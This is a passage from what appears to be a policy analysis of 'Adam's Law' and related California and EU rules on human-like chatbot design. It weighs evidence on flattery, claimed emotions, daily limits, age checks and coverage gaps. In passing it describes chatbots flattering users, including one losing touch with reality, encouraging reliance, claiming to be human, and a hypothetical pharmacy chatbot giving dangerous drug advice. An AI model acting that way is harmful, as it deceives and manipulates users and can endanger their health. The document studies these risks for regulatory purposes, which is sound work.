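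Some parts of Adam's Law have better support. The findings on approval and on relationship-seeking AI give reasons to restrict chatbots from flattering users or encouraging users to rely on them, although the experiment on approval did not study children. The ban on claiming emotions may do less to prevent over-trust in a chatbot's factual claims, because people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings took somewhat less of its advice, but it could still limit attachment. The evidence for the two-hour daily limit is weaker, since people in the ChatGPT study chose how long to talk.

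### Limits for everyone or only for some

The argument for limiting human-like design everywhere starts from the claim that notices are weak. If people respond to social cues despite knowing better, only a change in the design will protect them. Companies also can't reliably tell which users are vulnerable, and a user's condition can change. Adam Raine's parents say he began by using a chatbot for homework, which no regulator would have classed as risky. Supporters can add that users would lose little, because human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more competent in the ten-country experiment.

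But that experiment also counts against a blanket limit. If a name, an emoji and a friendly style barely change how much people trust a chatbot, removing them will barely reduce over-trust. Many people also want these features, and a voice helps people who can't read a screen.

Narrower limits can target behaviour that could plausibly cause harm, such as flattering a user who is losing touch with reality, but it is hard to decide whom and what to cover. Adam's Law requires an operator to either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so those protections also apply to adults wherever a company doesn't check ages. Age checks also wouldn't have protected the man in New Jersey. A rule against claiming to be human would have applied to him if it covered adults, and it would barely inconvenience other users, so there is a good case for applying it to everyone.

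Rules that cover only certain types of use also leave gaps. If Maya belonged to a pharmacy chain and handled only customer service, it would fall outside California's definition of a companion chatbot, even though a wrong answer about warfarin could put someone in hospital. The EU's guidelines treat health advice as riskier, but their proposed remedy is to remind the man more often that Maya is an AI. He already knows that, and the reminder doesn't include a warning that the ibuprofen could make him bleed.
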